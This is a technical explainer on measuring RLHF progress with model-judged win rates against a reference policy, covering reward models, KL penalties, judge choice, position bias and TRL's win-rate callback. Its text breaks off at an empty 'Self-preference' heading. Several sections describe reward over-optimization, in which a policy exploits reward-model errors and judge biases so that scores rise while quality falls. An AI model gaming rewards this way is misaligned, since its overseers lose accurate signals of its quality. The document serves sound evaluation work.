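# Checking RLHF training with model-judged win rates against a reference policy

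## What the win-rate check is and why training reward is not enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. People cannot read every answer the model writes during training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and scores the answers instead. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The win-rate check tests whether the answers have actually improved. At intervals during training, developers save a copy of the model and have it answer a set of prompts. A separate language model, the judge, compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better of the two. The simplest choice of reference is the model from before reinforcement learning began. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers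 the newer copy's answer.

### The training loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their procedure shows the parts of the loop clearly. They produced the initial policy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate human-written summaries. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x.

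Next came the preference data. Paid labelers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. To make the reward model, the team took the SFT model, added an output layer that returns a single number r(x, y), and trained it to minimize

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where y_w is the summary the labeler chose, y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Only differences between two answers to the same prompt enter this loss, so a score means little in isolation. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, give the example of a very good answer to one prompt that scores 1 and a mediocre answer to another that scores 100.

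The last step is policy optimization. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy little by little so that its answers earn more of the following quantity:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r_θ(x, y) is the score from the reward model, which has parameters θ. The policy under training is π^RL_φ, with parameters φ, and π^SFT is the initial policy. The logarithm measures how much more likely the trained policy is to write this answer than the initial policy was. Its average over the trained policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. If the policy has become a thousand times more likely to write some answer, the logarithm is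 about 6.9, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.69 from its score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

A run consists of many such updates, and developers save checkpoints along the way. The average training reward is the easiest curve for them to watch because the optimizer already computes it.

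### Reward over-optimization

The training reward is a prediction of what labelers would say, and it is sometimes wrong. The reward model has limited capacity and was trained on a modest number of comparisons covering a fairly narrow range of answers. Optimization pushes the policy toward answers that score highly, including some that the reward model overrates. Early in a run, higher-scoring answers are mostly better answers. Later, the easy improvements run out, and a growing part of each further gain in score comes from the reward model's mistakes. Reward over-optimization is the stage at which the training reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a regime in which a higher score from the reward model strictly lowers true reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*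 (2025) describes extreme cases in which models output nonsensical text.

Engineers usually guard against a misleading training score by testing on held-out data. In RLHF, this means using the reward model to score the policy's answers to prompts that were kept out of training. This detects a policy that has memorized its training prompts, but it doesn't detect over-optimization, because the policy brings the habit that the reward model overrates to new prompts, and the reward model overrates it there too. For example, if the reward model scores confident answers too highly whether or not they are correct, a policy that has learned to sound confident will also sound confident on the held-out prompts, and the held-out score will rise along with the training score.

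In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for RLHF experiments, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) plotted the reward model's average score on evaluation prompts against how often human annotators preferred the policy's answers to a fixed opponent's. As the score rose, human preference rose up to a point and then fell, so a developer who saw only that score would have kept training.

The reward model's errors also grow as the policy changes. Kutalev and Markoff trained a reward model on answers from a mixture of other language models, then tested it on pairs written by the model they wanted to train. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, close to chance. This case is extreme because none of the reward model's training answers came from the target model. But a reward model also becomes less accurate when the policy starts within the range of its training data and drifts away during PPO.

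### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring over-optimization with human labelers is expensive, because the effects are small and a curve needs many points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies. This let them measure the gold score at every stage of optimization, which is impractical with human labelers.

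The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and came down again. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with the initial policy's score set to zero. (This β is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above.) The constant α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the curve returns to zero at a distance e times as large, or roughly 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point the policy is worse, by the gold standard, than it was before training began, with a proxy score that is still going up. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope, but the authors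 report that it fits the rest well.

The gold score falls instead of leveling off, which well-behaved random noise in the proxy would not explain. If the proxy were the true score plus such noise, each extra unit of proxy reward would still raise true quality, though by less than a unit. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed quality with normal or tightly bounded noise. To explain the decline, they look mainly at answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a pattern that once went with quality, such as greater length, no longer does.

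Larger proxies delayed the decline, and more preference data improved gold scores. A larger policy made little difference to the timing: policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, and it acted much like stopping the run early. According to the paper, this finding may be sensitive to the experimental settings. If it holds, the penalty cannot determine when to stop, because someone still has to choose its size, and choosing it well requires a measure of quality independent of the proxy.

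The experiment's obvious weakness is that its "truth" was itself a neural network. It also leaves out a gap present in real runs, between what labelers mark and what people want. But Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with human labelers. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization helped. Under heavy optimization, the labelers' preference dropped far below the reward model's prediction, until the two were negatively correlated. The problem doesn't depend on having an explicit reward model either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that later work found the same pattern in methods that optimize directly on preference pairs.

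### The raw win rate

A win rate replaces the score with a choice between two answers. Let a checkpoint π and a reference ρ each answer the same N prompts, and let the judge read each pair. The raw win rate is

$$W(\pi,\rho) = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{N}$$

where a win is a prompt on which the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer. Some judges return a probability in place of a verdict, in which case the win rate is the average probability, times 100.

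On the win-rate scale, a policy compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two sides turns a score of W into 100 − W. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats both properties as requirements for any correction to a win rate. The 50% is exact if the two sets of answers are identical and the judge calls every pair a tie. When the policy samples its answers at random, 50% is the expected value, and individual measurements will vary around it. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can also violate both properties, which is one reason to shuffle the order.

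Take ten prompts, answered by a checkpoint and by the initial policy:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Initial policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 40% |

The checkpoint has five wins, two ties and three losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of (5 + 1)/10, or 60%, and gives the reference policy 40%. If ties counted as losses, the checkpoint would score 50% and the reference 30%, so the two rates would no longer sum to 100%, and a policy that tied with itself on every prompt would score zero. Dropping the ties gives 62.5% and 37.5%, which do sum to 100%, but the number of prompts counted then changes from one checkpoint to the next, and a policy that ties with itself on every prompt has no win rate.

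The 60% win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are. A checkpoint that is slightly but visibly better on every prompt could reach 100%. Ten prompts are far too few, since one changed verdict moves the result by ten percentage points.

### From human labelers to automatic logging

Stiennon and colleagues measured quality mainly by win rate, with people judging each model's summaries against the human-written ones in the dataset. Their RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. These win rates can be compared because both models were judged against the same reference summaries.

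Human judging is too expensive to repeat every few hundred training steps. In *AlpacaFarm*, one human evaluation of one model on 805 instructions cost $242. *AlpacaFarm* therefore simulated annotators by prompting commercial language models, which cut the price of a thousand comparisons from $300 to $12. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human annotator. The reference was Davinci003, an OpenAI model roughly as strong as the models being tested. Human judges put the win rate at 44% before PPO and 55% after it. For a parallel model trained on simulated preferences, the simulated judges gave 37% and 47%. The gains are about the same but the levels differ, which is a reason to compare win rates only when they come from the same judge.

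When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both the training preferences and the final verdicts, the decline did not appear in their plots. A developer relying on those plots would have believed that training could safely go on much longer. The double role alone does not seem to explain this, because the decline was visible when human annotators filled both roles. Dubois and colleagues suspect the cause is consistency, since the GPT-4 annotator contradicted itself far less than people do and cleaner labels make a better reward model.

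Cheap judges made it possible to run the check during training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a component of its widely used open-source training library that generates answers to the evaluation prompts at each evaluation step, has a judge compare them with answers from the reference model or the initial model, and records the win rate in the training log. The component is still in the library's experimental section.

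### Why a win rate and not some other score

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the choice of a win rate is more than a convenience. They ask what an evaluation must look like if it is to rest on preference data alone, and lay down two conditions. If there is one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer, the evaluation must go up when the probability of preferring the answer goes up. They call this preference-consistency. Prevalence-consistency requires cases to count in proportion to how often they occur, so that a model that writes answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time gets 0.7 of A's value plus 0.3 of B's. The same must hold for the mix of prompts and for the opponent's answers. They prove that the only evaluations to satisfy both conditions have the form

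$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\rho}\big[h\big(p(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where p is the probability that y beats y₀ and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Average reward is a valid measure of preference only under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Under that model, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778. Real preferences may not follow this rule, and even when they do, the developer has only an estimate of the scores.

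Zhang and Ranganath's experiments give a practical reason to measure against the initial policy. In some runs, they replaced the learned reward model with an oracle and used the same oracle as the judge, so reward model errors could not explain a bad result. One of these RLHF runs, with a weak KL penalty, still ended with a 42% win rate against its initial policy. A win rate below 50% can therefore come from failed optimization, without any over-optimization.

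The theorem's guarantee depends on the prompts and opponent the developer chooses and on the setting in which the developer collects preferences. If a language model does the judging, the win rate respects that model's preferences, and the proof does not show that users share them. The proportionality requirement is also disputable. A developer who worries more about one dangerous answer in a thousand than about a thousand slightly dull ones has good reason to reject it, and will need another test for the dangerous answer.

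## Choosing the reference, the prompts and the schedule

The same checkpoint can win 90% of comparisons against one opponent and 45% against another, so the developer has to choose the reference first.

### The reference

The reference is usually the initial policy. The developer already has it, and a win rate reliably below 50% means that training has made the answers worse, according to the judge. The developer can also test the setup before training starts by comparing the initial policy with itself. A win rate far from 50% suggests a fault, such as a prompt format that differs between the two sides or a judge that favors whichever answer comes first.

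A fixed outside model, like Davinci003 in *AlpacaFarm*, lets developers compare runs that started from different initial policies. Win rates of 70% and 65% can be ranked if both were measured against the same outside model, but not if each was measured against a different SFT model. With an outside reference, the win-rate curve no longer starts at 50%, so the developer also has to score the initial policy to know where training began. Collecting all of the outside model's answers before the run avoids losing access to them if the company retires the model.

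Stored dataset answers, such as the human-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, take no compute to generate and never change. Other groups can use the same ones. But some datasets contain careless answers that a modern model beats easily, and many tasks have no stored answers at all.

A developer choosing between two training methods can also compare one run directly with the other. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *GOPO* with two ways of turning reward scores into policy updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Their variant, GOPO, uses only the answers' ranking by score. The best of eight answers gets +2, the worst −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

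Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with both methods. They had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers at identical training steps, showing each pair in random order. GPT-5 chose a winner on each of five criteria, and the majority decided the comparison. With the largest model, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, across eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. On chat prompts it won between 46% and 59%, and five of the 24 results were below 50%. The paper's claim that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops is therefore too strong.

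A step-matched win rate shows which run is ahead but not whether either is improving, because two policies that deteriorate at the same pace stay near 50% against each other. Two runs at the same step may also have undergone different amounts of optimization. Choi and colleagues calculate that the random part of the gradient has an expected squared size 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)) times as large under GOPO, where G is the number of answers per prompt, or about 1.7 times with eight answers. GOPO therefore tends to move away from the initial policy faster, and some of its lead at a given step may come from having been optimized further.

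The team also compared the final GRPO policy with a GOPO checkpoint from about halfway through training, when GOPO's reward on held-out prompts matched GRPO's best. The GOPO checkpoint won between 50% and 53% of the time, which supports their claim that GOPO reaches similar quality in about half the steps. A developer would also need to compare each run with the initial policy to learn how much either method had improved the answers.

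### When the reference is too weak

A win rate cannot go above 100%, so it becomes less informative as the checkpoint gets further ahead of the reference. The Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate of how quickly this happens. In this model, a policy of quality s has a win rate of 100 × σ(s − r)% against a reference of quality r. If checkpoint B is 0.5 better than checkpoint A on this scale, it wins 62.2% of direct comparisons between them. The table shows both checkpoints' win rates against three references.

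| Reference | A's win rate | B's win rate | Difference | Extra wins for B in 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as A | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 61 |
| 2 units worse than A | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 points | 22 |
| 4 units worse than A | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 points | 3 or 4 |

Near 100%, the difference between the checkpoints shrinks faster than the random error does. If the two measurements are independent, separating A from B takes about 18 times as many prompts with the weakest reference as with the strongest. A judge that picks the wrong answer 2% of the time would also limit even a perfect checkpoint to 98%, and most of the remaining losses would be the judge's mistakes. An outside model that is far too strong causes the same problems near 0% when used as the reference.

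When the win rate is 85%, a small improvement in the policy raises it about half as much as it would at 50%. This is a reasonable point to add a stronger reference, such as an outside model or a frozen checkpoint from earlier in the same run. The developer should score a few checkpoints against both references and plot the results as separate curves, because going from 85% against the old reference to 60% against the new one doesn't mean the policy got worse. It is still worth comparing the policy with the initial policy occasionally, to check that it hasn't become worse than when training began.

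### The prompts

The evaluation prompts should not appear in any of the training data, including the SFT examples, the preference comparisons and the prompts for policy optimization. Overlap can bias the win rate in either direction. If the initial policy was trained on a prompt during SFT, it may have memorized a good answer, which makes the reference unusually strong. If the prompt appears in the reinforcement-learning data, the checkpoint has the advantage of having been trained on it. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because datasets often contain the same question in different words. Splitting by source is safer, for example by putting all of one user's conversations on the same side of the split.

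Testing on prompts from the same source as the training data shows whether the policy has learned the task, while testing on prompts from elsewhere shows whether the improvement carries over. Choi and colleagues used held-out prompts from the training datasets for summaries and chat. For instruction following, they trained on one dataset and tested on another, IFEval, whose prompts include requirements such as avoiding commas. A program can check these requirements, which provides a second measure of progress that doesn't depend on a judge.

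The set should also cover the kinds of request that users will make, in roughly the proportions in which they make them. Even then, one overall figure can hide a decline. In this invented example, 500 prompts fall into three categories:

| Category | Prompts | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and conversation | 350 | 60% | 70% |
| Factual questions | 100 | 52% | 48% |
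| Programming | 50 | 50% | 30% |
| All prompts | 500 | 57.4% | 61.6% |

The overall win rate rises by more than four points while the policy gets worse at programming. A developer who sees only the last row would choose the later checkpoint.

Fifty prompts are too few for a precise programming score, and a proportional sample of 500 will contain few examples of any rare category. The developer can solve this by including extra prompts from the rare categories, calculating each category's win rate separately, and weighting the results by how often users make each kind of request. The developer should choose the prompts and weights before training and keep them unchanged, so that changes in the win rate cannot come from changes in the test.

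### Generating the answers

The developer should generate the reference answers once and store them with the model version and sampling settings. Ten checkpoints then need 500 reference answers in total instead of 5,000. If the reference model wrote new answers each time, some of the change in win rate between checkpoints would come from random variation in those answers. A stored set may still be slightly better or worse than the model's average, but this affects every checkpoint in much the same way.

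Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and both sides should use the same value. A high temperature causes more random mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer answers, so a high temperature may harm the trained policy less than the initial one. Part of the trained policy's advantage would then disappear at a lower temperature. In one of Choi and colleagues' comparisons, between 1.7-billion-parameter models a fifth of the way through chat training, GOPO won 57% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 47% at 0.9. Chance may explain some of that difference. The most useful temperature to test is the one users will get, with a second as a check if the budget allows.

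The token limit, which caps the length of an answer, needs to match too. A model that reaches the limit stops mid-sentence, and judges tend to mark down unfinished answers, so a limit that is too low penalizes whichever side writes more. Policies often write longer answers as RLHF proceeds, so later checkpoints hit the limit more often. Suppose a checkpoint would win 60% of comparisons with complete answers. If the limit cuts off 12% of its answers and it wins only 10% of those comparisons, its overall win rate falls to 54%. On the win-rate curve, this drop looks like over-optimization. If a lower limit cut off the reference answers instead, the checkpoint's win rate would be too high.

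The developer should record the share of answers that reach the length limit, separately for the trained policy and the reference, and raise the limit if either share exceeds about one percent. Dropping the unfinished answers is worse because it removes the prompts that call for long answers. But if the finished product will have the same strict limit, the cut-off answers are real failures and should count in the score.

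### The schedule

The first measurement should be taken at step zero. Measuring at evenly spaced steps after that is simple but can miss a short peak in the win rate, especially with a large model. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models reached the same KL divergence as the smallest model in about half as many steps. An interval that suits a trial run with a small model may therefore be too long for the full-size model. Spacing the measurements by KL divergence instead of by steps avoids this problem.

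A developer can also store answers and judge them later, since 500 answers of ordinary length take up about one megabyte, while the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes. For example, the developer can generate and store answers at 40 points in the run, judge every fourth set, and then judge the sets on either side of the one with the highest win rate. The developer still has to keep the weights of any checkpoint that might become the final model.

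### Hugging Face's win-rate callback

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, measures win rates with `WinRateCallback`, code that the training program runs at each evaluation step. The developer gives the callback a judge and a trainer, the object that manages the training run. The trainer's evaluation dataset must have a column named `prompt`. The callback logs its result as `eval_win_rate`.

The initial policy supplies the reference answers only if the trainer has no reference model. A developer who gives the trainer a different reference model for the KL penalty also changes which model the policy is compared against in the win rate, perhaps without noticing.

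The main settings are:

- `num_prompts` limits how many evaluation prompts the callback uses; by default it uses them all. A developer who wants a balanced subset should build it in advance, because this setting controls only the number.
- `shuffle_order` randomizes which answer the judge sees first, and is on by default. Across many prompts this spreads out the effect of position bias, but the judge still sees each pair in only one order.
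- `use_soft_judge` asks the judge for a probability between 0 and 1 that one answer is better, in place of a simple choice. It is off by default.

Hugging Face's *Judges* describes several ready-made judges. PairRM is a dedicated ranking model that runs on the developer's own hardware and can return probabilities. Two others call a language model over the internet. Their default models, Llama 3 70B and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2024, so the developer should specify a current model. Both limit the reply to one token, which leaves no room for reasoning before the verdict.

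These judges normally return 0 or 1 to mark the preferred answer, so there are no ties to count as half a win. A value of −1 means the judgment failed, and Hugging Face leaves failures to the calling code to handle. If a program divides the number of wins by the total number of prompts, every failure counts as a loss for the checkpoint.

The callback doesn't correct for answer length or formatting, give a margin of error, or break down results by category. It also doesn't repeat each comparison in the opposite order. The evaluation tool in AG2, an open-source framework for building AI agents, judges each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the two verdicts agree. It reports ties, reversals and a confidence interval as well.

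WinRateCallback was once part of TRL's stable code, but version 0.26.0 moved it and the judges to `trl.experimental` in December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. In Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the March announcement of the first stable major version, the maintainers wrote that the common interface for judges "was never really used" and remained mostly as legacy code. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* does not currently list WinRateCallback among the stable components, and the callback's own documentation still gives the experimental import path. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, the maintainers may change or remove anything in that part of the library in any release, without notice. A developer should therefore pin the TRL version for the whole run and test the import before training begins.

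A short separate script is safer for a long project. TRL's stable LogCompletionsCallback can record the policy's answers at a chosen interval. The script can then match them with the stored reference answers and send both to the judge. It can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and report results by category.

### The cost of judging

With 500 prompts, two answer orders and ten checkpoints, the check needs 500 × 2 × 10 = 10,000 judge calls. By default, TRL's OpenAI judge stops at 1,000 requests, which is enough for one checkpoint in both orders.

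Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Suppose the instructions and prompt together take 500 tokens, each of the two answers takes 400, and the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning. Each call then reads 1,300 tokens and writes 300, so the check's 10,000 calls read 13 million and write 3 million. At illustrative rates of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the check costs $26 + $30 = $56. It would cost about $26 with a one-token verdict and $176 with 1,500 tokens of reasoning. List prices vary widely between models and change often, so the developer needs the chosen judge's current rates to price a real check. At the 2023 rate in *AlpacaFarm*, $12 per thousand comparisons, the 10,000 calls would cost $120.

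A cheaper judge can screen the checkpoints before a stronger one evaluates the best candidates. If the cheaper judge costs a tenth as much, all 10,000 calls cost $5.60. Running the stronger judge on the three most promising checkpoints adds $16.80. However, if the cheaper judge is systematically biased, perhaps toward longer answers, it may select the wrong three.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes using a cheap judge everywhere and correcting it with trusted labels on a small sample. Here the stronger judge could provide those labels on 50 randomly chosen prompts for each of the other seven checkpoints, for another $3.92. The simplest correction subtracts the gap between the two judges on the sample from the cheap judge's overall win rate. If the cheap judge gives a checkpoint 66% overall, and on the sample it gives 64% and the stronger judge gives 58%, the gap is 6 points and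 the corrected estimate is 60%. Fifty prompts give only a rough correction, but they can expose a large bias that grows during training.

The full procedure costs about $26 instead of $56. Saving $30 hardly justifies the extra work for a single run, but the work becomes worthwhile when a team is comparing dozens of runs or when the judge writes long reasoning before each verdict.

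## Choosing a judge and testing it

The judge is a language model with systematic errors of its own, and the win rate inherits them.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge reads a template that the developer has filled in with a prompt and two answers. A basic one looks like this:

```
Below are a request and two answers to it. Decide which answer
is better for the person who made the request. Consider
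correctness first, then whether the answer does what was asked,
then clarity. Do not favor an answer because it is longer or
comes first.

Request: {prompt}
Answer A: {first answer}
Answer B: {second answer}

Explain your reasons briefly. End with one line: A, B or TIE.
```

Nothing in the template should reveal which model wrote which answer. The developer should also remove any hidden reasoning the policy writes before its answer, because users won't see it.

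The tie option lets the judge avoid guessing between nearly identical answers, which are common early in a run. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides ties into "both good" and "both bad". In a win-rate check, a rise in "both bad" ties would show that a score near 50% came from pairs in which both answers failed. The judge in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) chooses among five levels, from "A much better" to "B much better", which also records how strong the preference is.

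AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues correct for length, scores each comparison with a probability. A developer can calculate this from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "A" and "B". If these are 0.63 and 0.27, and the checkpoint's answer is in place A, it gets 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7 of a win. A close call then adds about half a win instead of a whole one or none, which reduces noise. But some providers don't return token probabilities, and when a judge writes out its reasons first, they usually determine the verdict, so the final probability is close to 0 or 1.

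The judge can also score each answer separately, and a program can then compare the scores. The reference answers need scoring only once, so 500 prompts and ten checkpoints take 5,500 calls, compared with 10,000 for pairwise judging in both orders. But two answers can both get 8 out of 10 when a side-by-side reading would show that one is better. Li and colleagues argue that choosing between two texts is easier and more stable than giving one text an absolute score. Separate scoring doesn't eliminate order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that their scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores and on the order of the criteria.

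*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines pairwise comparison with scoring. Its judge reads the SFT model's answer and the trained model's answer together, scores each from 0 to 10, and gives a reason. The average difference in scores shows how large the improvement is, which a win rate can't do. A pairwise verdict is the simplest choice for computing the win rate.

### General and specialized judges

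A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge or use a model fine-tuned for judging. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 judges, including reward models, on 12 kinds of bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For most biases, they had a language model rewrite the pair so that the worse answer gained an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, and the better answer lost it. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

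| Judge | Type | Correct on original pairs | Flipped by length | Flipped by position | Flipped, all biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, reasoning | 83.9% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | General, reasoning | 83.8% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | General | 80.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 75.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Selene 1 Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned to judge | 75.2% | 23.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
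| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned to judge | 65.6% | 73.8% | 15.5% | 38.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models are less biased than fine-tuned judges and that reasoning helps. The first conclusion may be largely due to size, because all their fine-tuned judges have 7 to 13 billion parameters. Selene, one of those judges, has similar overall results to Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. Kimi K2, which the paper doesn't count among its reasoning models, does as well as o4-mini. A strong general model that is allowed to reason before judging is a sensible first choice, but the developer still has to test it. None of the 18 judges is a current frontier model, so the table is more useful for identifying errors to look for than for predicting how often a new judge will make them.

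Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal these weaknesses. Two of the reward models in the study were correct on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but the added biases flipped 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

Judges also have biases that nobody has listed. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for them. A "teacher" model rewrites worse answers so that the judge is more likely to prefer them, the judge explains its mistaken choices, and the teacher searches those explanations for new biases. The method keeps a bias only if adding it to answers in a separate test set raises the judge's error rate. It found 48 biases in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in the 14-billion version. The larger model's error rate rose from 37.7% to 47.8%. Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder test, on which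 four of five strong models did no better than guessing. They designed that test to provoke mistakes, so it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary answers.

A specialized judge can be worth training for a narrow field. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising inside chatbot answers, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences beat the majority vote of eight general models. The judge's training labels need to be different from the reward model's, or the two may learn the same mistakes.

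A rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, makes verdicts easier to check. It can also make the judge stricter than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when human experts decided that an answer failed a criterion, the language-model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The judges agreed less often when the experts decided that an answer met a criterion, probably because the two groups treated partly fulfilled criteria differently.

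### Position bias

Position bias varies in size and even in direction, so a developer can't look up a judge's bias and subtract it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But on the summarization dataset in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model leaned toward the second. Its verdict depended on the order in 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose whichever answer came second.

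The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Early checkpoints are therefore especially vulnerable, because their answers are still much like the initial policy's.

The two standard remedies are to show each pair once in random order or to judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 500 pairs and, on 75 of them (15%), picks whichever answer is shown first. On the other 425, it prefers the checkpoint's answer 255 times and the reference's 170 times, regardless of order.

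| Method | Wins from the 75 reversed pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint always first | 75 | 66.0% |
| Checkpoint always second | 0 | 51.0% |
| Random order, judged once | 37.5 on average | 58.5% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 37.5 | 58.5% |

With a random order, each reversed pair still counts as a full win or a full loss, depending on which answer comes first. For 75 such pairs, the standard deviation of the win count is √(75 × 0.25) ≈ 4.3 wins, or 0.9 percentage points. Keeping the same order for each prompt at every checkpoint removes some of this noise when comparing checkpoints. But the developer can't tell from a single reading how many verdicts depend on the order.

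Judging both orders does show this, but it takes twice as many judgments. Each reversed pair gets half a win, which removes the position effect but also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair. If the checkpoint's answer is actually better in 60% of pairs, reversed or not, the measured win rate is 58.5%. The loss grows with the number of reversals. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open-weight models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. At that rate, the measured win rate would be about 54.5%. Random mistakes alone can't explain so many reversals, because if each verdict independently picks the better answer with probability p, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

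The developer should record the reversal rate at every checkpoint, because the win rate can change when the reversal rate does, even if the answers are no better.

With graded verdicts, the two orders also allow an estimate of how strong the position bias is. *The Format is the Filter* assigns +2 to "A much better", 0 to a tie and −2 to "B much better". Let v₁ be the verdict when the checkpoint's answer is in place A, and v₂ the verdict when it is in place B. Then

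$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

where q is the preference for the checkpoint and b the preference for place A. If the judge says "A much better" in the first order and "tie" in the second, both q and b are 1. The judge favors the checkpoint's answer, and it also favors whatever is in place A. Over 500 pairs, a DeepSeek judge had an average b of −0.33, a slight lean toward place B. The calculation assumes that the five levels are equally far apart, and it becomes less reliable near the ends of the scale.

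### Self-preference

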